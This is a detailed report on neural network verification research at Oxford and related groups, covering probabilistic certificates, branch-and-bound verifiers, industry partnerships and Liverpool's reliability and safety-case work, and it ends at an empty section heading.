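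The digits are still the small images the group used in 2016, and tests on traffic signs were in progress at the time of the talk. If 99% of a region is safe, a random disturbance will probably do no harm, but an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. An unsafe 1% of the volume also doesn't mean a 1% chance of failure in use, because real disturbances aren't spread evenly over the region. The controller results are easier to apply, since a volume of starting states has a physical meaning and a controller usually has far fewer inputs than an image has pixels.

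Individual fairness, which Benussi and colleagues studied, needs a similar kind of proof. It requires a network to treat any two similar people alike. As in local robustness, small differences in the input must not change the output much. But someone has to define which people count as similar, and the property must hold for every such pair, not only for inputs near one example.

### Certificates for Bayesian neural networks

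An ordinary network gives an answer even for an input unlike anything in its training data, often with high confidence. Training a Bayesian neural network produces a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior. Each draw of weights from the posterior gives a slightly different ordinary network. If these networks give different answers for the same input, the system can report that its answer is uncertain. Kwiatkowska also argued in Amsterdam that requiring a network to have no adversarial examples at all is too strict.

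Let T be a set of inputs, S the set of acceptable outputs, and f_w the network with weights w. The probability of safety is then

P_safe = Prob( f_w(x) lies in S for all x in T ), with w drawn from the posterior.

Because the condition "for all x in T" is inside the probability, a randomly drawn network counts as safe only if it handles every input in T correctly. P_safe is therefore the probability that such a network would pass a full verification.

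Computing P_safe exactly would mean classifying every possible set of weights as safe or unsafe. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), Wicker, Laurenti, Patane and Kwiatkowska compute a lower bound instead. They take a box of weights, in which each weight has its own range, and try to prove that every network in the box is safe for every input in T. If the proof succeeds, they add the box's posterior probability to a running total. As long as the boxes don't overlap, the total can't exceed P_safe.

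Suppose the network is f(x) = wx and the posterior for w is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The input can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, and the output must be above 0.5. In the box where w runs from 0.6 to 1.4, the lowest output is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the whole box is safe. The box covers two standard deviations on each side of the mean, so its probability is 0.954, which is the certified lower bound on P_safe.

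The true probability is higher, about 0.987, because the output stays above 0.5 for all inputs whenever w is greater than 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. The certificate leaves out the safe weights between 0.556 and 0.6 and those above 1.4. Adding a second box from 1.4 to 1.8 would raise the bound to 0.977. With one weight, a few boxes bring the bound close to the true value.

With many weights, a box can contain very little of the probability. If it covers two standard deviations either side of the mean for each of 100 independent weights, its probability is 0.954^100, which is less than 0.01. Wider ranges would contain more of the probability, but the box would then include corners where many weights take extreme values at once, and the proof must cover those corners even if they almost never occur.

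To see how large this loss can be, suppose w in the example is the average of 100 independent weights, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. Variations in the individual weights mostly cancel out, so the average has a standard deviation of only 0.02. The chance that it falls below 0.556 is practically zero, so P_safe is practically 1. Yet the best single box, which requires every weight to be above 0.556, has a probability of about 0.27. More boxes would help, but splitting each weight's range in two already gives 2^100 of them. A real network adds further loss because the method bounds the outputs of each box approximately, and the bounds get looser as the box gets wider.

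One can avoid the boxes by sampling 1,000 networks from the posterior, verifying each separately and counting how many are safe. The proportion will be within about 0.04 of P_safe with 95% confidence, however many weights there are. Cardelli and colleagues had taken a statistical approach to these networks in 2019. A statistical guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, unlike a bound from boxes. For a large network, though, an estimate of 0.99 that is very probably close may be more useful than a bound of 0.27 that is certainly true.

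Both approaches depend on the posterior. Exact posteriors generally cannot be computed for neural networks, so researchers use approximations, and the certificate holds for the approximation. If the approximation assigns too little probability to bad weights, a bound of 0.95 can be mathematically correct and still give false confidence about the system in use.

The group extended the method to other properties, including decision safety, which concerns the single answer that a Bayesian network gives after averaging over its weights. This is the answer a doctor using the system would see. In an experiment on detecting pneumonia in small chest X-ray images, Wicker and colleagues computed certified lower bounds on decision safety at different resolutions. Kwiatkowska summed up the results as "Limited scalability, more progress needed!" A later paper examines the most unstable 5% of cases, which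 a good average can hide.

In other work, the Bayesian network predicts how a physical system will respond to a controller. The team then bounds the probability that the system reaches its goal over many steps without hitting an obstacle. Alessandro Abate of OXCAV co-authored this research. It is closer to the model-based half of the project's title than the work on images is, because a controller can use the network's predictions to plan.

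### When robust learning is possible

When a verifier finds a fault, the developer has to retrain the network and try again. Gourdeau, Kwiatkowska and their Oxford colleagues Varun Kanade and James Worrell asked whether an algorithm could instead learn a robust rule from the start with a reasonable number of examples. They studied inputs made of bits, of which an attacker may flip a limited number. A learned rule fails on an input if it disagrees with the true rule on that input or on any altered version the attacker can produce.

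They proved that no algorithm can do this for every distribution of data, apart from trivial cases. If every training example is the same point x, and two possible true rules agree on x but disagree on a neighbouring point z, the examples can't show which rule is true. Whatever label the learner gives z will be wrong under one of the two rules, and an attacker who can move x to z will then succeed every time. Ordinary learning doesn't have this problem, because z never comes up in the data.

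The positive results show that simple rules can be learned efficiently and robustly if the data follow certain distributions, such as the uniform distribution, and the attacker's power is limited. These theorems don't cover image classifiers, but they show that more training data can't guarantee robustness if the data contain no information about what happens near the training examples.

### Causes and interventions

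The causal theme uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables, such as a disease, its symptoms and a test result, with probabilities for how each depends on others. They are not neural networks. In 2021 Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska studied how a decision rule performs after the situation has changed. For example, a rule may do worse when a hospital starts testing a different group of patients. Their method gives a provable guarantee on the rule's performance under such changes, called interventions. To keep the computation manageable, they represent the probabilities as a circuit of sums and products. Hjalmar Wijk, then a doctoral student, was first author of a 2022 extension to probabilities that are known only approximately.

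Later work in the group, by Daqian Shao and others, dealt with hidden causes. In Kwiatkowska's example, a popular conference raises both air fares and ticket sales, so a system trained on past data may wrongly predict that raising fares will attract customers. Jet fuel prices help isolate the effect of fares on sales, because they affect fares but have no direct effect on whether people want to travel. Shao and colleagues used such variables to estimate the effect of a decision, and proved that their estimate converges to the true effect under certain conditions.

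### Games with neural perception

The multi-agent work built directly on VERIWARE. The team extended PRISM-games to find equilibria of concurrent stochastic games, in which players choose their actions at the same time and chance affects what happens next. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, while in a correlated equilibrium, the players follow a shared signal, as drivers follow a traffic light.

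A game may have several equilibria, and the software lets the user choose between two criteria for selecting one, social welfare and social fairness. Suppose one equilibrium gives the two players payoffs of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The software selects the first under social welfare, because the total is higher, and the second under social fairness, because the payoffs are equal.

The team then had the players perceive their environment through neural networks. In one example a car has to park, and a network converts its exact position into a square on a grid. The car decides what to do from the square alone. Its position is continuous, so there are infinitely many states and an ordinary model checker can't list them. The algorithm instead computes the preimage of each square, which is the region of all positions the network assigns to it, and works with these regions, splitting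 them further where necessary. The group's research on single networks thus became a component of its research on models, which was the aim stated in the grant's title.

In a second example, a car approaches a pedestrian who may cross the road or turn back. The car knows the pedestrian's intention only through the prediction of a network trained on video. The team assumed that the pedestrian knows everything and tries to cause a crash. This is unrealistic, but a strategy that limits the risk against such a pedestrian also limits it against any other in the model. The guarantee applies to a simplified model, with two successive pedestrian positions and a short list of accelerations. The parking examples used grids of 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 squares, and the larger one needed a simpler perception network.

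### Modelling human behaviour

For the theme of human-like decision making, Olejnik and Kwiatkowska worked on games whose players reason about each other's mental states. The team tested the approach with the trust game, a standard experiment in economics. One player hands over some money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to give back. People played against a bot that used the team's model to make its decisions. According to CORDIS, the experiment gave "new insight" into social trust, but the entry doesn't specify the insight.

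In related work on robots, Yu and colleagues studied planning for an agent with a "trembling hand", which sometimes takes a different action from the one it intended. Yu, Parker and Kwiatkowska also worked with Shili Sheng and others on planning a robot's route through a crowd. Their system predicts where pedestrians will go and uses its past errors to decide how much room to leave around each prediction. It blocks any action that would raise the risk above a threshold the user sets. Kwiatkowska reported that the system outperformed existing methods on recordings of real pedestrians.

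### The outputs against the objectives

The project came closest to meeting its first objective. It produced new kinds of guarantee for ordinary networks, Bayesian networks, fairness and controllers, although mostly for small systems. In a 2023 paper from the project, Tobias Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Mario Fritz pointed out a drawback of using such guarantees. If a system falls back on a human whenever it can't certify an answer, attackers can make it useless by causing enough uncertified answers, even if none of them is wrong.

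The second objective's games have working software, but the "cognitive aspects" are less developed. The CORDIS report up to March 2024 still lists integrating them into game models as future work. A 2024 paper on games in which players' expectations affect their payoffs moved in that direction.

The project achieved less on the compositional framework. The clearest use of the idea is in Wang's work on circuits, which combines probability calculations, whereas the objective concerned systems of interacting agents. The case studies cover safety, fairness and trust, but accountability is absent from the report's account of the results.

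The software was also divided among several tools. The CORDIS list includes several releases of PRISM and PRISM-games, while PREMAP, the Bayesian tool DeepBayes and Olejnik's cognitive agents are separate programs. Anyone analysing a system with all of these features would have to combine the tools themselves.

The length of the publication list shouldn't count for too much. It includes ten doctoral theses, but the group's page links only four of the students who wrote them to the grant, and one of the other theses is from Birmingham. The list also includes a few late papers on language models and on learning from human feedback, subjects that aren't in the original objectives.

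Four months before the grant ended, Kwiatkowska said in Amsterdam that the remaining challenges included scalability, robust learning and support for interactions with human decision makers. She also said that machine-learning models were growing more complex while the use of certification lagged behind.

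## Work with companies and applied consortia

Companies build most of the systems that might need a certificate, so they are the obvious customers for this research. Oxford's verification researchers have written papers with company scientists, shared grants with firms, founded a spin-out company, and left the university for jobs in industry. Some of these links are better evidence than others that a company wanted neural network verification. A joint paper at least shows that someone at the company worked on the problem. A joint grant may include verification among many items, and a firm that hires a verification researcher may want them for something else.

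### Branch and bound with DeepMind

The clearest case of joint work comes from Kumar and Torr's groups in Engineering Science. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that several verifiers that looked different were all forms of branch and bound. Four of the five authors worked at Oxford and the fifth, Pushmeet Kohli, at DeepMind. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to networks that classify images, and a journal published this longer version in 2020. Its acknowledgements don't mention any money from DeepMind, so the company's recorded contribution is Kohli's work.

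The team first adds layers to the network to give it a single output that is positive whenever the property holds. For example, if an image of a 3 must keep its label, the score for 3 has to exceed nine other scores, and the extra layers compute the smallest of the nine margins. One search can then check all nine conditions, whereas earlier work had split some complex properties into separate queries.

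As an example of the search, suppose a verifier tries to prove that the output y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x is never negative for x between −1 and 1. It first bounds each term separately, finding that ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two lower bounds gives y ≥ −0.5, but the true minimum is 0. The bound is too low because the terms reach their minimums at different values of x. ReLU(x) is 0 only when x is zero or negative, while −0.5x is −0.5 only at x = 1.

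The verifier then splits the range at x = 0, where the ReLU switches on. To the left, ReLU(x) is 0, so y = −0.5x. To the right, ReLU(x) is x, so y = x − 0.5x = 0.5x. In both cases y is never negative. The split helps because the ReLU is a straight line on each side, which lets the verifier combine the terms before computing a bound. If it still bounded the terms separately, the right half would give a lower bound of −0.5.

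Pruning means discarding a piece once its lower bound proves the property there. In this example, the verifier discards both pieces immediately, which completes the proof. In a larger network, some pieces would remain, and the verifier would split them again. The verifier also evaluates the network at actual points during the search. If the property had been y ≥ 0.1, trying x = 0 would have given y = 0, a counterexample, and the search would have ended.

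Because the number of pieces can grow exponentially, the verifier's speed depends on where it splits and how tightly it bounds the output on each piece. Bunel and colleagues use a small network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, that computes −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). The task is to prove that the output stays above −5. Each ReLU can reach 4, so bounding them separately gives a lower bound of only −8.

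Planet, an earlier verifier, gets a tighter bound by drawing a straight line above each ReLU, joining its values at the two ends of its range. With s = x₁ + x₂, the two lines are (s + 4)/2 and (4 − s)/2, which always add up to 4. The output is therefore at least −4, which proves the property without a split. Reluplex caps each ReLU at its maximum of 4, which gives −8 again, so it would have to split. In a full network, finding the best bound from such lines means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with only linear constraints, which takes much longer than adding up intervals.

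The table compares the two earlier tools with three of the team's own methods, BaB, BaBSB and reluBaB. The times are averages for one piece of the search, on 20 test properties.

| Method | Where it splits | How it bounds | Time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | At a neuron, in no preferred order | Straight lines, calculated once | 0.0015 s |
| Reluplex | At a neuron whose value it keeps having to correct | Looser caps | 0.30 s |
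| reluBaB | At the first undecided neuron | Straight lines, recalculated for each piece | 1.69 s |
| BaB | Halfway along the widest input | Straight lines, recalculated for each piece | 2.11 s |
| BaBSB | Along the input that a quick estimate favours | Straight lines, recalculated for each piece | 1.81 s |

The team's methods took over a thousand times as long on each piece as Planet did, but they needed far fewer pieces. The main test was ACAS, a set of networks that recommend turns to help an aircraft avoid a collision, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. BaBSB settled 98.4% of the 188 properties within an hour, while Reluplex, the best of the earlier tools, settled 79.3% in two hours. BaBSB reached Reluplex's success rate almost a hundred times faster.

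Much of the gain came from choosing splits well. BaBSB needed about a tenth as many pieces as BaB, which differs only in how it picks the input to split. Recalculating the bounds for every piece accounted for most of the remaining gain. Splitting inputs instead of neurons made little difference by itself.

The hundredfold figure probably overstates the gain from the new methods. Reluplex and Planet solved their linear programs with GLPK, while the team's code used Gurobi, a commercial solver that may be faster. Bunel and colleagues warn readers to allow for this, but they don't measure how much of the speed-up it explains.

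ACAS also suits a method that splits inputs, because its networks have only five. BaBSB did badly on MNIST networks, which have 784. The longer paper introduces BaBSR, which splits at neurons instead. It scores each undecided neuron by roughly estimating how much a split there would raise the bound, and computes all the scores in one backward pass through the network. It also accepts looser bounds inside the network, because tight ones would take too long to compute.

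The larger of the two MNIST networks had 4,804 neurons, far fewer than the VGG16 network that DLV had searched. Planet, Reluplex and reluBaB couldn't settle any of the easier properties within 100 seconds. The strongest competing method was a mixed-integer program, which gives each ReLU an on/off variable and uses Gurobi for the search. BaBSR did better than the mixed-integer program on the larger network. On the smaller one, BaBSR did better on easy properties but narrowly worse on the hardest, perhaps because its scores become unreliable after many splits. The mixed-integer program did clearly better in another test, on 81 problems with small networks whose neurons were strongly correlated.

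Neither paper's experiments include DLV, a tool from Kwiatkowska's group. The 2017 paper excludes it along with other methods that "do not provide formal guarantees". The longer version classes it as unsound, meaning that it can disprove false properties but cannot prove true ones. Huang and colleagues had claimed a guarantee for DLV, provided that no step hides a change of label. The two Oxford departments were working on the same problem with different standards of proof.

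The 2018 timings have dated much more than branch and bound, which the 2026 competition winner, α,β-CROWN, still uses. Bunel and colleagues had identified the linear programs as the main bottleneck and suggested using graphics processors to tighten bounds with little computation. Not every later use of branch and bound derives from the Oxford work, since the technique dates from 1960 and other groups' verifiers from 2018, such as ReluVal and Neurify, also fit the scheme. The journal paper mentions one direct successor, a 2020 method by Jingyue Lu and Kumar that trains a graph neural network to choose the splits. Lu and Kumar also co-wrote the journal paper, so this shows continuity within the group rather than influence outside it.

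### Three shared projects

Kwiatkowska's group joined three applied projects through joint grants. Oxford's list of her staff links one postdoc to each project, compared with nine for FUN2MODEL.

Min Wu's post from 2019 to 2021 was associated with the Innovate UK project "Enabling Rapid Adoption of Artificial Intelligence through an Anonymised Data Protocol and ...". The title suggests two obstacles to adoption: organisations can't freely share personal data, and people hesitate to rely on a model whose answers they don't understand. Wu had the background to verify such models, since her doctoral thesis was on evaluating the robustness of deep networks with provable guarantees. An explanation gives reasons for one answer, but it is not a guarantee and may not reveal whether a slightly different input would change that answer.

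The staff list doesn't give the project's partners or budget. The University of Oxford index of verification projects includes FAIR and ELSA but not this project. There is too little on record to tell what Oxford contributed or whether the work involved any proofs.

FAIR, the "Framework for Responsible Innovation for Responsible Adoption of AI in the Financial Services Industry", is much better documented. Its main partners are the bank HSBC and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The University of Oxford's *New Prosperity Partnership to drive responsible AI adoption across UK financial sector* lists Accenture, Microsoft, the Mozilla Foundation, Quantexa and Privitar among the affiliates. The project began in December 2021 and is due to end on 30 November 2026.

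FAIR is a Prosperity Partnership, a business-led award funded jointly by EPSRC, businesses and universities. The University of Cambridge's *New research project aims to make the UK a global leader* puts the total for the eight partnerships announced together at almost £60 million. The average is about £7.5 million each, but the awards varied (Cambridge's was £8.6 million) and the announcements don't give a figure for FAIR.

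The project starts from the premise that the many principles for trustworthy AI can conflict in practice. The University of Oxford's *FAIR* gives several examples. To test an algorithm for fairness, a bank may have to collect more sensitive personal data, which is bad for privacy. Making a system more transparent may help people game it. The partners therefore want to work out the trade-offs on real business problems and build a shared "sandbox" where firms can try out solutions.

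"Validation and certification methods for AI models" is one of FAIR's six research areas. The others include privacy technology, synthetic data, and how risks to one firm relate to risks to the whole system. The principal investigator is Lukasz Szpruch, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Lukasz Szpruch is the PI for FAIR*, and the University of Warwick leads the work on security and privacy. Oxford doesn't lead the project, but Kwiatkowska is a member of the team. Minghao Liu has held a research post on the project since 2024, and the project page also lists Daqian Shao, who worked in Kwiatkowska's group on hidden causes.

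Finance could be a good fit for the group's methods. A model that decides on loans may have a few dozen inputs rather than the thousands of pixels in an image, and FUN2MODEL researchers had already learned to certify fairness between similar applicants. But FAIR's public descriptions are mostly statements of intent, and they include no report of anyone certifying a model in use at HSBC or another partner.

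The third project, ELSA (European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI), is closer to the group's own subject, but Oxford's records have even less on it. Francisco Quinzan held a research post from 2023 to 2025, and the staff list marks the project "under UK guarantee". The list doesn't include Oxford's share of the money or the other partners.

Brexit is almost certainly the reason for the guarantee. The UK did not become an associated member of Horizon Europe, the EU's current research programme, until January 2024. Before then, British universities could win places in its projects but generally couldn't receive EU money for them, so the British government promised to pay their share. FUN2MODEL didn't need this arrangement because it came under the previous programme. For Quinzan's work, the arrangement mainly meant that British public money paid for Oxford's part in a European project.

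### Diffblue, Amazon and Five AI

Daniel Kroening has both co-founded a spin-out and moved to a large firm. He co-founded the spin-out, Diffblue, while he was a professor at Oxford. Its main product writes unit tests for Java programs. A unit test runs one small part of a program and checks the result. The company grew out of his older specialism, the analysis of ordinary software. Its product uses machine learning to help check code written by people, rather than checking neural networks themselves.

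Kroening's present work at Amazon, on the correctness of an AI compiler, is closer to neural network verification. Such a compiler translates a network into instructions for particular chips, and a mistake in the translation could undermine a proof about the network. But even a perfect compiler would preserve the network's faults, so if the original labels a stop sign as a speed limit, the compiled version will too. Amazon's hiring of Kroening is therefore good evidence that it values formal methods, but little evidence of whether it wants certificates for networks' decisions.

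Torr's link is with Five AI, a British company that developed software for self-driving cars. In the 2020 paper, Bunel and colleagues thank Five AI and the Royal Academy of Engineering without giving a reason. The company may have helped with the research or only sponsored one of the researchers. The experiments used public or synthetic test sets, none of them from Five AI. The one about vehicles, which predicts whether two of them will collide, came from Planet's developer. Unlike Diffblue, Five AI has a documented connection to neural network verification, but there is no sign that it applied the results to its cars.

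### What the companies obtained

The team released all its code and data, so DeepMind got nothing from the branch-and-bound papers that its competitors couldn't also have. It may have benefited from Kohli's experience of the problem and his acquaintance with the Oxford researchers. Kumar later joined the company, though one joint project is weak evidence of why he moved. Amazon gained an experienced researcher, and the financial firms in FAIR got a say in the research questions because the programme takes its problems from their business.

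None of the papers and project pages mentions a product that relies on an Oxford certificate for a neural network. Such products may still exist, since companies don't usually publish their internal checks, and any firm could have used the released code without telling Oxford.

There are practical reasons to expect companies to make little use of verification, though. A certificate applies to one trained network, so a company would have to repeat the proof each time it retrained its model. The networks in the branch-and-bound experiments were also far smaller than many commercial ones. Local robustness covers only part of what a bank or carmaker has to worry about. For example, a loan model certified as locally robust could still turn down the wrong people if its training data were poor.

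In July 2025 the University of Warwick's *New partnership to develop insurance for AI risks* (2025) announced AI2, a £2 million Prosperity Partnership between the insurance group AXA and the universities of Edinburgh, Warwick and Oxford. Szpruch is again the lead academic. The partners plan a framework for auditing AI systems on measures such as accuracy, bias and privacy. The Maxwell Institute's *£2 million project to develop insurance for AI risks* (2025) says the aim is to enable insurers to price and underwrite risks in areas such as transport and healthcare.

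An insurer needs to know how often a system will fail in use and what each failure will cost to set a price. A local robustness certificate gives neither number. The probabilistic guarantees that Kwiatkowska's group works on look more useful, but P_safe is a probability over a network's weights, and someone would still have to link it to the rate of accidents on the road or in a hospital. Neither announcement names the Oxford researchers in AI2, so it is unclear whether anyone from the verification groups is working on this link.

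## Xiaowei Huang at Liverpool and Wenjie Ruan at Lancaster and Exeter

Xiaowei Huang's group at the University of Liverpool tries to calculate how often a neural network fails in use. Huang left Oxford in 2017 with a method for proving robustness near a single image. His group now builds broader arguments for a system's safety, in which a proof is one piece of evidence among several. Wenjie Ruan arrived at Oxford in 2017 and later continued the 2018 work on reachability at Lancaster and Exeter. The two still publish together, and several younger researchers have worked with both.

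### What they knew before Oxford

Huang came to Oxford from the University of New South Wales in Australia. His University of Liverpool page lists papers on logic and model checking going back to 2010. They are about systems of several agents and cover questions such as whether an agent can know some fact, or whether a group of agents has a strategy that guarantees an outcome. Some give algorithms for checking such properties automatically. He therefore already knew how to search a system's states exhaustively, which is also how DLV works.

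At Oxford, Huang worked on trust between autonomous agents as well as neural networks. He gave a talk there on trust in November 2015 and published a logic for reasoning about it in 2017, the year of the DLV paper. Kwiatkowska's group returned to the topic in FUN2MODEL.

Ruan started further from verification than Huang did. According to his staff page at the University of Science and Technology of China, he took degrees in automation and control at Central South University, then a doctorate at Adelaide. His old Lancaster profile also lists a job as a control engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His Oxford page lists a paper on choosing the best settings for a machine that dries cut tobacco. That is an optimisation problem, and the 2018 paper with Huang and Kwiatkowska also treats verification as optimisation. The idea may have come from Ruan's background, but there is no record of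 which of the three authors proposed it.

### The Liverpool laboratory and its funders

Huang was teaching at Liverpool by spring 2018, where he first taught computer game design. He founded the Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Laboratory (TACPS), which works on software-controlled machines such as cars and underwater vehicles. He is now a professor and heads artificial intelligence in his school. His page lists ten postdocs and research associates, past and present, and fifteen doctoral students.

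Researchers with Oxford ties have continued to join Huang's group, including Rajarshi Roy, a FUN2MODEL postdoc in 2024–25, who arrived in 2025. Huang also kept writing with Oxford colleagues after he left. A University of Liverpool publication list includes the 2020 journal version of the survey of neural network safety, which he wrote with Kroening, Ruan, Min Wu and others.

Huang's first funder at Liverpool was the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. The table shows the main awards on his official list of grants.

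| Funder | Subject | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Dstl | Test metrics for AI | May 2018–March 2020 |
| Dstl | Test coverage metrics, second version | October 2019–March 2021 |
| Dstl | Safety of autonomous underwater vehicles | October 2020–October 2022 |
| Innovate UK | Decentralised learning | October 2022–March 2024 |
| European Commission | RobustifAI, on generative AI | June 2025–May 2028 |
| EPSRC | Rare events in large language models | March 2026–February 2027 |
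| European Commission | Trustworthy neural network controllers | December 2026–November 2028 |

The official list gives no sums. Huang puts RobustifAI at €9.3 million on his own page, but 18 partners in 11 countries share that money, so an equal split would be about €0.5 million each. As coordinator, Liverpool probably receives more. The partners include Siemens, Thales and Collins Aerospace, as well as Guy Katz of the Hebrew University, who led the development of Reluplex, DLV's early rival. They plan to test their methods on self-driving cars, robots that care for patients, and the work of cybersecurity teams.

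Huang has led projects worth more than £1.86 million according to his official profile, or more than £10 million according to his own page. The profile is older, and RobustifAI alone would account for most of the difference. Both figures cover whole projects, so they may include money that went to other institutions.

Smaller awards paid for some of the applied work. Innovate UK and the defence company Leonardo funded a five-month project in 2024 on searching technical documents with language models. Another Innovate UK project aimed to predict how road defects develop. *PI Projects*, evidently the project list of Huang's former postdoc Yi Dong, includes a £1.9 million Innovate UK project on the safety and efficiency of ships and ports, which Dong runs at Liverpool with Huang.

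### Testing and statistical guarantees

Dstl's first two grants were about testing. In ordinary software, engineers measure what share of a program's instructions and branches their tests run. A neural network has few such branches, so Huang's group proposed counting neurons, or combinations of neurons, instead. If no test activates a particular neuron, the network's behaviour when that neuron is active remains untested.

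Their tool DeepConcolic looks for the missing tests. It runs the network on an existing input, picks a behaviour that no test has yet produced, and uses symbolic reasoning to find a change to the input that would produce it. The name combines "concrete", for the actual run, and "symbolic". This method finds errors, and engineers can use the coverage score to decide when to stop testing. But a network can still misclassify images after its tests have activated every neuron, because the same neuron takes part in both right and wrong answers.

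The group looked for guarantees that would work for larger networks than exact verification can handle. It first worked on PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. According to Huang's page, the group's bounds are tighter than earlier ones but still loose for large models. The group then turned to randomised smoothing and conformal prediction, both statistical techniques developed elsewhere.

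Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in each pixel, and the network labels at least 90% of all possible noisy copies "car". A theorem guarantees that the answer stays "car" after any change to the original image with an L2 size below 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32, where 1.28 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 90% of the time. The proof uses only the network's labels, so it works for a network of any size or design. In practice one estimates the 90% from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies only to the classifier that returns the most common label, not to the original network.

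Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels. A developer takes 99 labelled images that weren't used to train the network and scores how badly the correct label fits the network's output on each. The 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new image, the system returns every label that scores no worse than the cutoff. This set has at least a 90% chance of containing the correct label, provided the new image comes from the same source as the 99.

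Huang's page describes both randomised smoothing and conformal prediction as giving certificates for individual inputs. This is accurate for randomised smoothing, but the standard guarantee of conformal prediction is an average over inputs, which can hide a serious weakness. If a tenth of images come from murky water, a system could include the right label 93% of the time in clear water and only 60% of the time in murky water, and average about 90%.

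The publication dates of these approaches overlap more than the page suggests. It presents them as a progression, with each approach addressing the limitations of the last, but the group published its first framework for safety arguments in 2020, while still working on exact methods, and was publishing new verification papers in 2025.

### From robustness to a failure rate

None of these guarantees shows how often a network will fail in use. A network might be locally robust at 95% of test images and still be unreliable, if the remaining 5% resemble the images it receives most often. Calculating the failure rate also requires knowing how often each kind of input occurs.

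Software engineers call that information an operational profile and used such profiles long before deep learning. Xingyu Zhao, a leading author of the Liverpool work on reliability, wrote his doctoral thesis on software reliability at City, University of London, in 2016, according to AcademicJobs. It reports that he then worked at Heriot-Watt University before joining Liverpool in January 2021. This part of the Liverpool programme therefore probably owes more to City than to Oxford.

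Zhao, Huang and others divide all possible inputs into small cells. Each cell should be small enough that everything in it deserves the same label. For cell i, they estimate the probability pᵢ that an input in use will fall there, and the share λᵢ of inputs in the cell that the network gets wrong. The probability that the network misclassifies the next input is then

p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … , summed over all the cells.

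Suppose there are only two cells, one for images from clear water and one for those from murky water. Clear water accounts for 90% of images, and the network fails on 0.1% of them. Murky water accounts for the other 10%, and the network fails on 2% of them. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029, or about three failures in a thousand images.

More than two-thirds of the total comes from murky water. Halving the failure rate there would reduce the total to 0.0019, slightly better than eliminating every failure in clear water. A developer can use this calculation, but not an overall accuracy figure, to decide where to collect more training data.

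λᵢ depends on the network's robustness in the cell. If a verifier proves that the network gives the right label throughout a cell, λᵢ is zero. If it finds a counterexample, λᵢ is above zero, and sampling inputs in the cell gives an estimate of its value. PREMAP, the Oxford tool that measures how much of a region is safe, could in principle supply a bound.

Engineers can test the network on typical inputs and count its mistakes, but showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure, and a person has to label every input. If the cells are drawn correctly, one labelled image supplies the label for its whole neighbourhood, so the team can create more tests there without further labelling.

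### SOLITUDE and the safety case

Dstl's grant on underwater vehicles, which began in October 2020, funded SOLITUDE (Safety Argument for Learning-enabled Autonomous Underwater Vehicles). These vehicles are a demanding test for the approach because visibility changes and an operator may be unable to intervene in time.

A safety case divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. Suppose a vehicle uses a camera to recognise its docking station, and engineers decide that it may collide with the station at most once in 10,000 dockings. Their hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm, identifies misclassifying the station as one possible cause of collisions. If 2% of misclassifications would lead to a collision, the network may misclassify the station in at most 0.0001 / 0.02 = 0.005 of dockings. If, for simplicity,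 each docking depends on one image, the calculated rate of 0.0029 meets this requirement.

An assessor would want to know how uncertain that figure is. If the true failure rates could be as high as 0.2% in clear water and 3% in murky water, the total rises to 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.0048, still just below the limit. The rest of the safety case would use other evidence. Liverpool's approach combines verification and testing with runtime monitoring, in which a separate program checks for unfamiliar images or other signs of failure while the vehicle operates.

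This argument can fail even when the arithmetic is right. The weakest assumption is often the operational profile. If the vehicle moves to a river estuary where 30% of images are murky, the unchanged network's failure rates give 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0067, which no longer meets the requirement. Developers usually have to estimate the profile before deployment, when they know least about how people will use the system.

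High-dimensional inputs also produce too many cells. Splitting each pixel's range in two gives 2^784 cells for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, far too many to list. Researchers can sample cells in proportion to their expected frequency, or compress images into fewer variables before drawing the cells. Both methods introduce error, and a sample may miss a rare cell in which the network nearly always fails. Zhao, Huang and colleagues have described their own solutions to the problems of scale and scarce labels as preliminary.

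Images from a moving camera also come in sequences. An engineer might design the vehicle so that it collides only if the network fails on three images in a row, and calculate the probability of a collision as 0.0029³, or about 2 in 100 million. That figure would be far too low if the failures occur together. Silt that obscures the station in one image will probably obscure it in the next two.

Finally, an operational profile describes ordinary conditions, but an attacker can choose unusual ones. Someone who knows that the network fails in murky water can stir up the seabed. This limitation matters to Dstl, a defence laboratory, and is a reason to keep worst-case proofs alongside the average.

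According to Huang's page, the group validated its safety cases on real systems, including an underwater vehicle. Such trials can reveal hazards that a safety case overlooked, but they can hardly confirm a collision rate as low as one in 10,000 dockings, because that would take tens of thousands of dockings.

The group has also applied the idea to robots with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. A 2024 paper, "Reachability Verification-Based Reliability Assessment", uses verification tools to check the paths a robot may follow in particular tasks, then weights the results by how often each task occurs. The method combines the reachability analysis familiar from Oxford with operational profiles from software reliability.

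### Ruan at Lancaster, Exeter and Hefei

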